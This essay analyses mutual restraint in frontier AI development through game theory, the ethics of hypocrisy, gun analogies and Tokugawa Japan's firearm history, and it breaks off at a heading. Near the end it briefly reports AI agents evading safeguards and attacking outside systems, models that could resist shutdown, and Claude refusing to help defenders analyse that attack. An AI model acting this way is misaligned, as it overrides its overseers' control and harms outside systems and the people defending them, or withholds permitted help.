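# Mutual restraint in frontier AI production, and the comparison with guns

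## What frontier AI production is, and why rivals race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do this work, nearly all in the United States and China. Since 2023 researchers, and lately the heads of some of these companies, have called for the work to slow down so that safety measures can keep up. Restraint is unilateral if a party limits itself whatever the others do, and mutual if each party limits itself on condition that the others do the same. Much of the dispute is about fairness. Critics hold that a state or company cannot ask others to slow down while it carries on, and they commonly compare one that does so to someone who keeps a gun and wants the neighbours to hand over theirs. Fairness aside, the parties are rivals, and each has reasons to keep going even if all of them act in good faith.

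### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process text, images and computer code for weeks or months, adjusting those numbers until the model predicts the material well. Developers then train it further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and test it. Finally, they run it for customers, which the industry calls inference.

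All of this uses compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a laboratory's compute among customer service, research on stronger models and safety research. All three use the same chips, so a laboratory can slow its progress without shutting down by moving chips from research on stronger models to the other two.

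Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much compute the leading developers have. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. In 2025, about half of that computing power went to research and training and half to serving users. Experiments probably use more of the research half than final training runs do, as Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2024. A rule that capped only the largest training runs would therefore leave much frontier research unrestricted.

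Spending has grown at a similar rate. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the large cloud companies, which own most of the data centres, would invest $770 billion in 2026.

Researchers are the other scarce input, and AI models now do part of their work. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents used by researchers at OpenAI has recently doubled about every month. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, which is one reason a small lead can look so valuable to whoever holds it.

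Five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, with wide margins of error for Google and Meta. China's developers are technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts their best models about six months behind the American ones. Developers release new models quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 17 November.

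### What a limit could apply to

Chips are the easiest input to count because they are physical objects that few firms design and few own in bulk. Nvidia remains a major supplier, while Google and Microsoft now make their own chips, according to *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so an inspector could learn much about them from the companies that rent it to them.

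Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power. Training runs take place inside them, so an agreement could cap the size of a run or permit large runs only in data centres that inspectors audit. Research is harder to limit because much of it consists of ideas that people carry from one employer to the next. An agreement could still restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers alongside a restriction on compute.

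Any such limit needs verification, a way for the parties to check that the others comply. They chiefly fear breakout, in which a party secretly or suddenly resumes the forbidden activity to gain a lead. Breakout is easier than the size of the data centres suggests. Epoch AI points out that a lot of the world's AI compute lies outside the frontier laboratories, and an owner could in principle turn some of it to frontier work. And if developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites, or to get the same result from fewer chips, large and visible data centres will no longer be a reliable sign of frontier training. Katzke and Futerman (2025) concede this in *The Manhattan Trap*, though they are generally hopeful about verification.

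### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. What one state does to protect itself makes another less safe, so both arm and neither gains. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when the attacker has the advantage.

AI closely fits the first of these conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for almost twenty years. The software's owner can use such a model to repair the flaws, and an attacker can use it to break in. A rival government that watches the model being built cannot know whether the model's owner plans to repair flaws or exploit them, and would be unwise to assume the owner plans only repairs.

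It is less certain whether AI gives the attacker an advantage. Katzke and Futerman consider the extreme case of a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) whose winner could disable the other side's nuclear forces. They argue that a state that believed its rival was close to this capability would have reason to attack the rival's data centres first, with cyber or conventional weapons. A project that a government started for its protection would then cause the war it feared. The argument depends on superintelligence giving its holder a decisive military advantage. Anyone who doubts that it would has less reason to fear such an attack, and also less reason to race.

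### The race in a single round

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the dilemma a simple form. Two sides, A and B, each decide whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will decide. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 1 |

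If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same four numbers in his computer tournaments.

Trust does not help here, because A would have even more to gain from racing if it were certain that B would stop. Alarm about the technology does not help either, unless it changes the order of the payoffs. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* ("Nobody brakes alone", 2026) concludes that AI executives can therefore publish sincere warnings and release new models in the same month without contradicting themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that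 more than 1,200 employees of the companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 acknowledging that no single laboratory can realistically slow down by itself.

### When winning alone is worth less than stopping together

The payoff of 5 in the table applies only if the winner keeps control of what it has built. Suppose instead that racing carries a 15% chance of losing control, the figure that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes from surveys of AI researchers. Suppose also that each side would count such a loss as −15. Racing while the other side stops is then worth 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 15 = 2, less than the 3 that each side still gets if both stop.

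A now does better to stop if B stops, but still does better to race if B races. The two payoffs in the right-hand column also fall, to −2.25 for stopping and −1.4 for racing, because a loss of control would hurt even a side that had stopped. Both sides stopping and both sides racing are now stable outcomes, and both sides prefer the first. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Neither side wants to cheat a partner who complies, and the only reason left to race is fear that the other side will.

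With these payoffs, A should stop if it thinks B is at least 46% likely to stop. Katzke and Futerman use starker numbers: each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the side it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table gives these numbers only if one reads the column player's payoff first, as their text requires.) With their numbers, a side should stop if it thinks the other has at least a one in nine chance of stopping. The worse the race looks compared with the joint stop, the less confidence each side needs in the other, which is why they think verification can work even if it is far from perfect. In a trust dilemma, cheating a partner who complies is already unprofitable, so inspection only has to show each side that the other is complying.

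They also give a contrasting example. An American government is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance and a loss of control equally bad. Building then carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so the government knowingly accepts the risk and builds. If its estimate for China fell below 10%, it would wait, by the same reasoning.

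This all depends on whether governments and companies believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues find that the race remains the only stable outcome when states rate the harm from losing control low enough, or when they are nearly tied. A less familiar possibility is that the parties prefer racing to mutual restraint. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong, and two who always choose the safe one earn 59. Joint safety earns more on average only if the risk of ruin at the end exceeds about 13%. Players who think the risk is lower than that expect to do better if both race, so inspections would give them no reason to stop.

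The prize may also be smaller than the racers suppose, because a lead may not last. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* expresses doubt that the first laboratory with a self-improving model would stay ahead for more than a month or two, since competitors follow quickly and can hire one another's staff. If so, the 5 was too high, and the case for racing would be weaker even for people who think the technology quite safe.

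### The race over many rounds

Because rivals meet more than once, restraint can hold even with the original payoffs, where a side gains by cheating its partner. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each side stops for as long as the other does, but races forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. This can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough, as Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains.

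Write d for the weight that each side gives the next round against the present one. With d = 0.9, a gain in the next round counts for nine tenths of the same gain now. Two sides that stop for ever each collect 3 in every round, a stream worth 3/(1 − d). A cheat whom nobody detects for k rounds collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every round after that, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint holds when the first sum is at least as large as the second:

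3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, that is, d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Both sides must value the future that begins when cheating is discovered at least half as much as the present. The longer cheating stays hidden, the more patient they have to be.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Faster detection therefore makes restraint easier to keep, even if what the parties want stays the same. A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If the payoff from racing alone were 4 instead of 5, the right-hand side would fall to one third, and restraint with four hidden rounds would require a d of about 0.76.

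Mutual restraint holds only if both sides are patient enough. Maor (2010) states in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that when players differ in patience, grim trigger works only if each player's discount factor, d, is above a threshold. One government that thinks no further than the next election, or one company that needs its next round of funding, is enough to undo the bargain.

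Besides patience, the number d reflects how likely each side thinks it is that there will be another round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both sides race in that round because no later punishment can follow. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the start. A state that expects superintelligence to settle the contest for good expects such a last round. If a breakout could succeed before anyone noticed it, the threat to resume racing would come too late, however patient the two sides were. For such a state, restraint therefore depends almost entirely on detecting the attempt in time.

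Quick detection carries its own risk, because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see secrets that bear on a state's security. Katzke and Futerman follow the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in seeing this as the main reason arms control is rare. Grim trigger also allows no forgiveness, so one false alarm would end the agreement as surely as a real breakout. Parties to an actual treaty would want milder penalties and some way to clear up suspicions, but milder penalties deter less.

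### What a game for two leaves out

The numbers in these games are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a government values winning the race or avoiding it, and the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.84 would change with the payoffs. A more robust result depends only on how a party ranks the outcomes. A party that prefers racing alone to stopping together has to be deterred, while one that prefers stopping together needs only reassurance that its rivals will stop too.

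Roussel and colleagues defend the choice of two players by arguing that chips and talent are concentrated in very few places. The assumption is plainly wrong for companies, and the number of players matters because each must be confident that all the others will keep their word. If a company has ten rivals, each independently 95% likely to keep its word, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

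The players in the table are also equals, but real rivals seldom are. A leader can survive a pause that would end a follower's hopes of winning. In one situation Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader stops because it fears catastrophe, while the follower sees its chance and keeps racing. According to its title, the experiment with the safe and unsafe options found the same tendency, with players taking risks because they had fallen behind.

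Finally, AI companies are subject to governments, which may also race each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes war games about the future of AI in which companies raced each other, sometimes with their governments' backing, and governments raced each other directly. A government can change the incentives of companies under its law by fining a firm that cheats or closing its data centre. No authority can do as much to the United States or China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that the two races are linked. He thinks Washington leaves its companies unregulated largely because it is racing China, so the two governments would have to reach an agreement before there could be any effective control of the companies.

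## The demand to stop first, and the comparison with guns

People who object that a company cannot ask others to stop building frontier AI while it continues may mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others. They may mean that the company has no right to demand what it does not do itself, or that no rival would agree because the company would end up ahead. They may also mean that the company cannot believe its own warning, since it would not be building frontier AI if it thought the technology was so dangerous.

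### The right to ask

Standing is the right to make a demand of others, and a person may lose it by not meeting that demand themselves. Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which begins with Zvi Shtauber, then Israel's ambassador to Britain, telling the BBC in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberate attacks on civilians. Cohen asked whether Shtauber was in a position to condemn anyone with that principle, and set aside whether the principle was true. He described two ways to reject a critic's condemnation without defending the act, which are to reply that the critic has done the same sort of thing or that the critic shares responsibility for the act itself.

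Rivals in a race can easily give both replies. If an American company asks a Chinese laboratory to slow down, the laboratory can answer that the company is building the same technology, and that Chinese work would be less urgent if the American work stopped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that slowing down was impossible because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). This is the American version of the laboratory's second answer, and a Chinese executive could give the same reason.

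The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others because they violate the equality of persons. Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame, but hypocrites protect that interest for themselves and disregard it in the people they criticise for the same conduct, as if their own interests counted for more. Noam Chomsky's *Who are the global terrorists?* applies a similar rule to states, that anyone who proposes a principle for antagonists must accept it for their own side. Carey lists several rivals to Wallace's account, including the view that hypocrisy is wrong because it deceives or manipulates people. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends Wallace's account against critics who think that hypocrites lose their standing for some other reason.

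If Wallace is right, what matters is whether those asking others to stop exempt themselves. A company does so if it tells others to stop while it carries on, but not if it proposes that everyone stop, even if it is still building at the time. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Amodei suggested on 30 November 2026 that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Such rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Joseph, in *Why artificial intelligence may be a better judge of what’s worthy*, compares Amodei to a Marxist who flies business class and feels for the passengers in economy. That Marxist would look silly scolding the person in the next seat, but he could consistently vote for a law abolishing business class.

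Amodei's position is less even-handed towards China. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he also wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead. His defenders can say that this unequal treatment is justified, because equality only requires treating like cases alike, and a dictatorship with the strongest AI would be worse for the world than a democracy with it. But Beijing will never accept that reason, so it cannot give Amodei standing with the government he most needs to persuade.

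Isserow and Klein observe that people whose actions do not match their words are not necessarily hypocrites, since they may have changed their minds or suffer from weakness of will. *What's So Bad About Hypocrisy* (First Things, 2009) adds that real hypocrisy involves pretence. A company that openly builds what it says it fears is not pretending to abstain, though it may have other faults and still owes an explanation of why it has not stopped.

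Standing concerns who may blame whom, and a person without it can still be right, as a doctor who smokes can be right about lung cancer. *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel’s condemnation of terrorism?*, a reply to Cohen, applies his own test to him and argues that he had no standing because his condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger. Anyone in a dispute can make this move against anyone else, but the outcome would not change how wrong attacks on civilians are. Similarly, proof that every AI executive was a hypocrite would not change the chance that a model escapes human control. People who build no frontier models could also still make the demand. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, that he wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier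 development.

### Terms that leave the asker ahead

Taken literally, the claim about incentives is correct, since a side in the prisoner's dilemma gains nothing by stopping while the other races. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports the Chinese version of the complaint for the state newspaper Global Times. The commentator Ma Jihua told the paper that everyone wants the others to slow down while they keep running, and that leaders start to favour a slowdown when staying ahead gets harder. Mint's *America versus China* likewise describes the American executives as backing a slowdown just large enough to keep them ahead of Chinese AI.

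A slowdown on all sides is a different offer, even if it leaves the leader in front. The follower will compare it with what it expects from the race. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to the follower, losing it 0, and a safe second place under an agreement 4. If the follower sees no risk of catastrophe, it should sign when it puts its chance of winning below 40%. Now add the 15% chance of losing control from the earlier example, again counted as −15. If q is its chance of winning when nothing goes wrong, racing is worth

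0.85 × 10q − 0.15 × 15

and this is less than 4 whenever q is below about 74%. So a follower that takes the danger seriously may accept unequal terms that it would otherwise refuse. One that doesn't will probably regard the same terms as a trick. A government that cares mostly about its rank would value second place at much less than 4, and would be harder to win over.

A party that blames its rival for its own refusal to slow down also suggests that it would slow down if its rival did. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from legislating against AI risk, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to agree. Amodei's remark in January 2026 was not a conditional offer (a public promise to stop or slow if named others do so too), because he named no terms, but Beijing could learn from it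 what stood in the way of a slowdown.

Rules that apply equally to everyone can still favour whoever asks for them. David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's science and technology council, made this objection to Amodei's proposals of November 2026. He wrote that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that start-ups cannot.

### Whether the asker believes the warning

E. J. Antoni writes in *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (Townhall, 2026) that the AI companies could slow themselves down whenever they wanted. Each could, but in a prisoner's dilemma even a company that sincerely fears the technology carries on. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that AI would have to develop more slowly for society to adopt it well, and that this would take some coordination.

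A company's conduct is evidence of whether it believes its own warnings only to the extent that believers and disbelievers would act differently. Suppose a company that didn't believe its warnings would certainly keep building frontier AI, and a company that did would have a 90% chance of doing so because of its rivals. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company believed its warnings should lower that only to 47% after seeing it continue.

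A delay is better evidence, because it costs money. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic recently delayed pre-training (the first stage of training) of its next model by six weeks. But a company may delay one model without thinking the whole industry must slow down. Meta held back its Muse agent over safety concerns, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes an industry-wide slowdown.

At some level of danger, continuing to build frontier AI would contradict the warning about it. Three simple games by Grace help to identify that level. In the first, building weapons costs 1, and if only one side has weapons, it takes 10 from the other. In the second, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds. In the third, building carries a 50% chance of that loss. The table gives one side's expected payoffs.

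| Who builds | Ordinary weapons | Certain ruin | Even chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| The other side only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both sides | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If ruin is certain, neither side gains by building. If the chance of ruin is 50%, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to copy the other. With these payoffs, that holds whenever the chance is between 45% and 90%. In that range, a side will build if its rival builds but would still prefer that neither did.

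Grace admits that she made the numbers up, and the lower threshold depends heavily on how bad she assumes ruin would be. If ruin is a loss of 30 instead of 10, that threshold falls from 45% to 22.5%. The upper threshold stays at 90% however bad ruin is, because ruin strikes those who abstained as well as those who built. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Someone with that estimate who thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race could keep building while his rivals do and still sincerely prefer that everyone stop.

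This defence is weakest where it assumes that a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If each new competitor makes the others move faster and ruin more likely, then abstaining is worth more than the table shows, and a company that believes its own warning needs a better excuse for continuing.

### Three comparisons with guns

In the gun comparison, two people point guns at each other across a room. Both would be glad to see the guns on the floor, but neither will lower his own first because the other might then shoot. This standoff illustrates the claim about incentives, and Amodei's remark about adversaries describes much the same predicament. The standoff shows why a demand that the other side stop first will fail, but the two could still agree to lower their guns together.

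American gun-rights advocates make another comparison, arguing that gun laws disarm only the people who obey them. In Townhall, Antoni grants that firearms and powerful AI are both dangerous in the wrong hands, but argues that gun laws leave criminals armed and that slowing AI would not bind hackers or Chinese military laboratories. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* uses the same reasoning against ControlAI, a group that wants to ban the development of superintelligence. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, warns that if the government control that Anthropic and OpenAI are allowing over their models became normal, it would damage freedom more than any gun law. The analyst Mittelsteadt told Reason, without comparing AI to guns, that American law would not stop a bad actor abroad from building a murderous AI but could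 hinder good actors who want to use AI for defence.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute turns this comparison against its users in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Gun-rights advocates say that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one. Zuckerberg argues for wide access to advanced AI as a balance of power, which Wroe likens to giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones shoot better. Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his argument, and Wroe takes this as a sign that the balance is unreliable elsewhere too.

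A hypothetical gun maker who calls for gun laws but goes on selling guns illustrates a charge that critics of the AI companies make in other terms. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* uses a comparison with drug companies that design their own rules, and Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes only regulation that it has designed. Common Dreams objects to a company that warns of catastrophe and then sells its shares to the public before any authority can assess the risk. We may learn something about the gun maker's motives from its sales, but not whether gun laws would save lives.

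### Who could disarm both sides

A state can disarm two armed citizens at once, so neither has to trust the other. No authority can do the same to the United States and China, so the standoff describes them better than it describes two citizens. It also isn't obvious that they should want such an authority, since one strong enough to disarm both would itself be dangerous.

American AI companies are in the position of the citizens, because the federal government could bind all of them at once. Amodei asks for such a law, arguing that nothing else can make everyone comply. This weakens the comparison with the gun maker. A maker that closed its factory alone would lose its customers to competitors, so it can reasonably ask for a rule that binds the whole trade and keep making guns until there is one.

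The argument about disarming the law-abiding is stronger between countries than within one, because an American law does not reach a Chinese laboratory. That is a good argument against relying on an American law alone, but it does not count against the agreement with China that Wroe recommends.

### A weapon that may act against its holder

A gun can kill its owner by accident, but unlike an AI agent, it does not make plans. AI agents have already acted outside the tasks their developers set. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found ways around their safeguards and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. Anthropic reportedly tells investors in its draft prospectus that its models could resist shutdown.

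This difference weakens the comparison with a standoff the most. People whose own guns might shoot them have a reason to put them down whatever anyone else does. An ordinary gun belongs in the first column of Grace's table, and an AI that its builder cannot control belongs in one of the other two. She compares the extreme case to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to do it. The parties dispute how far AI has moved from the first column. Donald Trump has called the fear that AI could take over the world a hoax, and anyone who agrees with him would see the race as an ordinary standoff.

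Antoni argues that defenders need models at least as capable as those of the attackers. This makes sense if the danger comes from human criminals, but such models help much less if a law-abiding company loses control of its own model, because the company is then the source of the danger. His main example involves both problems. He writes that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's model Claude, Claude refused because of its safety rules, and the defenders turned to a Chinese model. This shows a real drawback of restricting what law-abiding people may do with AI, but the attackers in this case were the agents of a law-abiding company.

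The gun maker is also safer from its own product than an AI company would be. If the AI companies are right about the danger, a catastrophe would harm their executives too, which gives those executives a selfish reason to want a law.

### Peaceful uses and copies

Someone who lowers a gun gives up protection and little else. A side that ended work on AI would also give up medical research, new industries and a great deal of money. Wroe, who favours restraint, grants that AI is more than a weapon and might help with many of humanity's greatest problems. The comparison with a standoff therefore understates what each side would lose by stopping, and the argument about the law-abiding gains some force, because a ban would take away more than their defence. But limits can preserve much of what AI offers beyond defence. If developers stop building stronger models, hospitals and laboratories can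 go on using the present ones.

A stolen model also differs from a stolen gun because the thief can copy its weights, the numbers set in training, as many times as he likes. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and Wroe warns that users can then remove the safeguards. Mint cites a Mozilla report that put the best open-weight models only 4.4 months behind the best proprietary American ones.

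Once such a model is released, a law against misusing it restrains only those who obey, much as the gun-rights writers say of gun laws. But nobody can copy a model that hasn't been built, so a limit on the few frontier developers also limits what criminals can download some months later. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against rules on the use of released models, but a weak one against limits on building the next ones, as long as those limits cover every frontier developer.

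### Standing still and disarming

Guns change slowly, whereas each generation of AI models is more capable than the last. Restraint in AI can therefore mean holding capabilities where they are, as if two armed people kept their guns and agreed not to buy bigger ones. Amodei asks for even less. He proposes pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Neither arrangement requires developers to give up capabilities they already have, which makes the standoff much less frightening than it looks.

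Followers still have a reason to complain. Suppose one side is six months behind and both improve at the same rate. If both halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current level. If both stop, the follower never reaches that level.

A fixed ceiling is better for the follower. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed something close to one in November 2026, with shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans and a requirement that laboratories prove they have safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The leader reaches such a ceiling first and has to wait while the follower catches up, so in effect the leader stops first. This resolves the follower's complaint but gives the leader less reason to sign.

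The growth in AI models' power strengthens the other two comparisons. A developer that pauses while others advance falls further behind every month, whereas a law-abiding owner's old gun works as well as ever after criminals have ignored a new law. A frontier AI company that keeps working while it waits for a law adds to the danger it wants the law to limit, whereas a gun maker can wait and go on selling last year's gun. Ya Libnan counts eleven weeks between Amodei's first call for pacing and his second, during which Congress passed no new law and the models grew more powerful.

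### Hiding a gun and hiding a data centre

A gun is easy to hide, but Shooting News Weekly, which is hostile to bans, concedes that a secret AI project would be about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. This greatly weakens the argument about disarming the law-abiding, which assumes that outlaws can keep what the law forbids. It also makes the standoff easier to end, since each side can see a good part of what the other is doing. It has little bearing on the comparison with the gun maker, whose factory was never secret.

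The magazine replies that concealment will get easier. People can now make guns at home with 3D printers, and the magazine expects advanced AI research to fit in a basement one day because computing has become so much cheaper. If so, limits on data centres would delay the technology, but nobody can predict for how long. The most capable models may continue to need the largest data centres, in which case a basement could produce only models far behind the frontier. Those models could still be dangerous.

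## Three historical attempts to limit firearms

Governments have often tried to limit guns. From 1603 to 1867, a single government regulated them throughout Japan, which was at peace. Under the Brussels Act of 1890, the colonial powers kept modern rifles from Africans while arming their own troops with them. At the Hague Conference of 1899, Russia proposed that it and its rivals all give up new kinds of firearms.

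### Noel Perrin's account of Japan

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. By the 1590s gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces, according to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), a survey of firearms in the period that followed. The Tokugawa family won the wars and ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1867.

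Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then went back to the sword, stopped using guns after 1637, and lived almost without them for more than two hundred years. If he was right, a country had mastered an advanced weapon and then renounced it. The book came out during the Cold War, and some readers took it as a lesson about nuclear weapons. RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb* reviewed it together with a book on the dangers of nuclear war. Perrin also thought the episode proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life. The historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see that it proved this.

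Both sides of the American gun debate have used Perrin's history of Japan. Supporters of gun control treat Japan as proof that strict laws work. David Kopel, a gun-rights advocate, accepts Perrin's history but says the rulers could remove the guns only because they were dictators on an isolated island. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, argues that both sides are explaining something that never happened. Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's thesis since the 1980s, but few people outside Japan have read their work.

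Accounts of Japan's limits on firearms usually begin with the Sword Hunt of 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took power, ordered peasants to hand over their weapons. The first article of his order lists guns, but the second mentions only swords, and his officials mainly wanted swords. Wearing a long and a short sword together marked a man as a warrior, and Hideyoshi wanted to fix the division between warriors and peasants. A 1590 list for an area near Osaka records 250 swords, 2,730 short swords and 26 guns.

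Peasants owned guns throughout the period when Perrin thought Japan had none. Enomoto cites records showing that in 1687 peasants in the domain of Matsumoto had more than 1,000 guns, while warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns by 1836. After a great peasant uprising in 1637 and 1638, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his lands. His successor returned them in 1639, when, by Perrin's account, Japan was giving up guns. One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns.

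Perrin was closer to the truth about production. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by the end of the century. The Japanese also knew of flintlocks, which replaced the matchlock's burning cord with a spark from a flint, from 1643, but never adopted them for their armies. Japan therefore kept its guns but stopped improving them, which is much more like a pause in AI development than disarmament.

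### Why restraint lasted in Japan

The shogun had power over everyone who might have started an arms race. He made the regional lords spend long periods in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The journeys also used up money that the lords could have spent on weapons. Gunsmiths at Nagahama needed permission from Edo for what they made. In return, they received a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would have less reason to sell in secret. Guards at checkpoints on the roads to Edo searched travellers for weapons.

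Peace gave people fewer reasons to want guns for fighting. Villagers had once needed weapons against raiders and hostile neighbours, but now their lords dealt with such threats. Under an order of 1610, the shogunate could destroy a whole village if its people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Peasants used their guns against boar and deer, under licences that the villages helped to administer. In one recorded case, villagers refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because they thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted more.

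Lords and peasants also practised a kind of mutual restraint. When peasants rose against their lord, usually to bargain over taxes, they fired guns as signals but not at people. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to fire on peasants unless the peasants had used guns too. This resembles the strategy in repeated games of holding back as long as the other side does. Both sides had good reasons to hold back, since a lord who shot his own peasants could lose his authority over them, and peasants who shot at their lord would turn a negotiation into a war. But the shogun also had authority over both sides and could punish either.

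Isolation mattered because no foreign army tested the old matchlocks. That changed in the nineteenth century, when Western powers forced their way into East Asia. Japanese gunners took up Western methods after Britain defeated China in the Opium War, according to Hoya, in *Bakumatsu [Late Tokugawa] Period*, a set of lecture slides on Japan's firearms and armies. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 modern guns. At an 1865 contest in the Satsuma domain, matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target 200 yards away, while an eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader sent every bullet halfway through it.

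The shogunate was by then too weak to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the domains arm themselves. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868, then joined another domain, Choshu, in overthrowing the shogunate. Two centuries of restraint ended within about fifteen years of the first serious threat from outside. None of the conditions that sustained that restraint exists between the United States and China today. The two countries have no common ruler, neither is isolated, and each watches what the other builds.

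Japan's strict modern gun laws came instead from the Allied occupation, which in 1945 ordered the Japanese government to disarm its people. By the end of March 1946 the police had collected nearly 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords. Enomoto notes that the United States, whose constitution protects the right to bear arms, founded one of the strictest systems of gun control in the world. It could do so because it had won the war and had troops in Japan to enforce the order.

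### The Brussels Act

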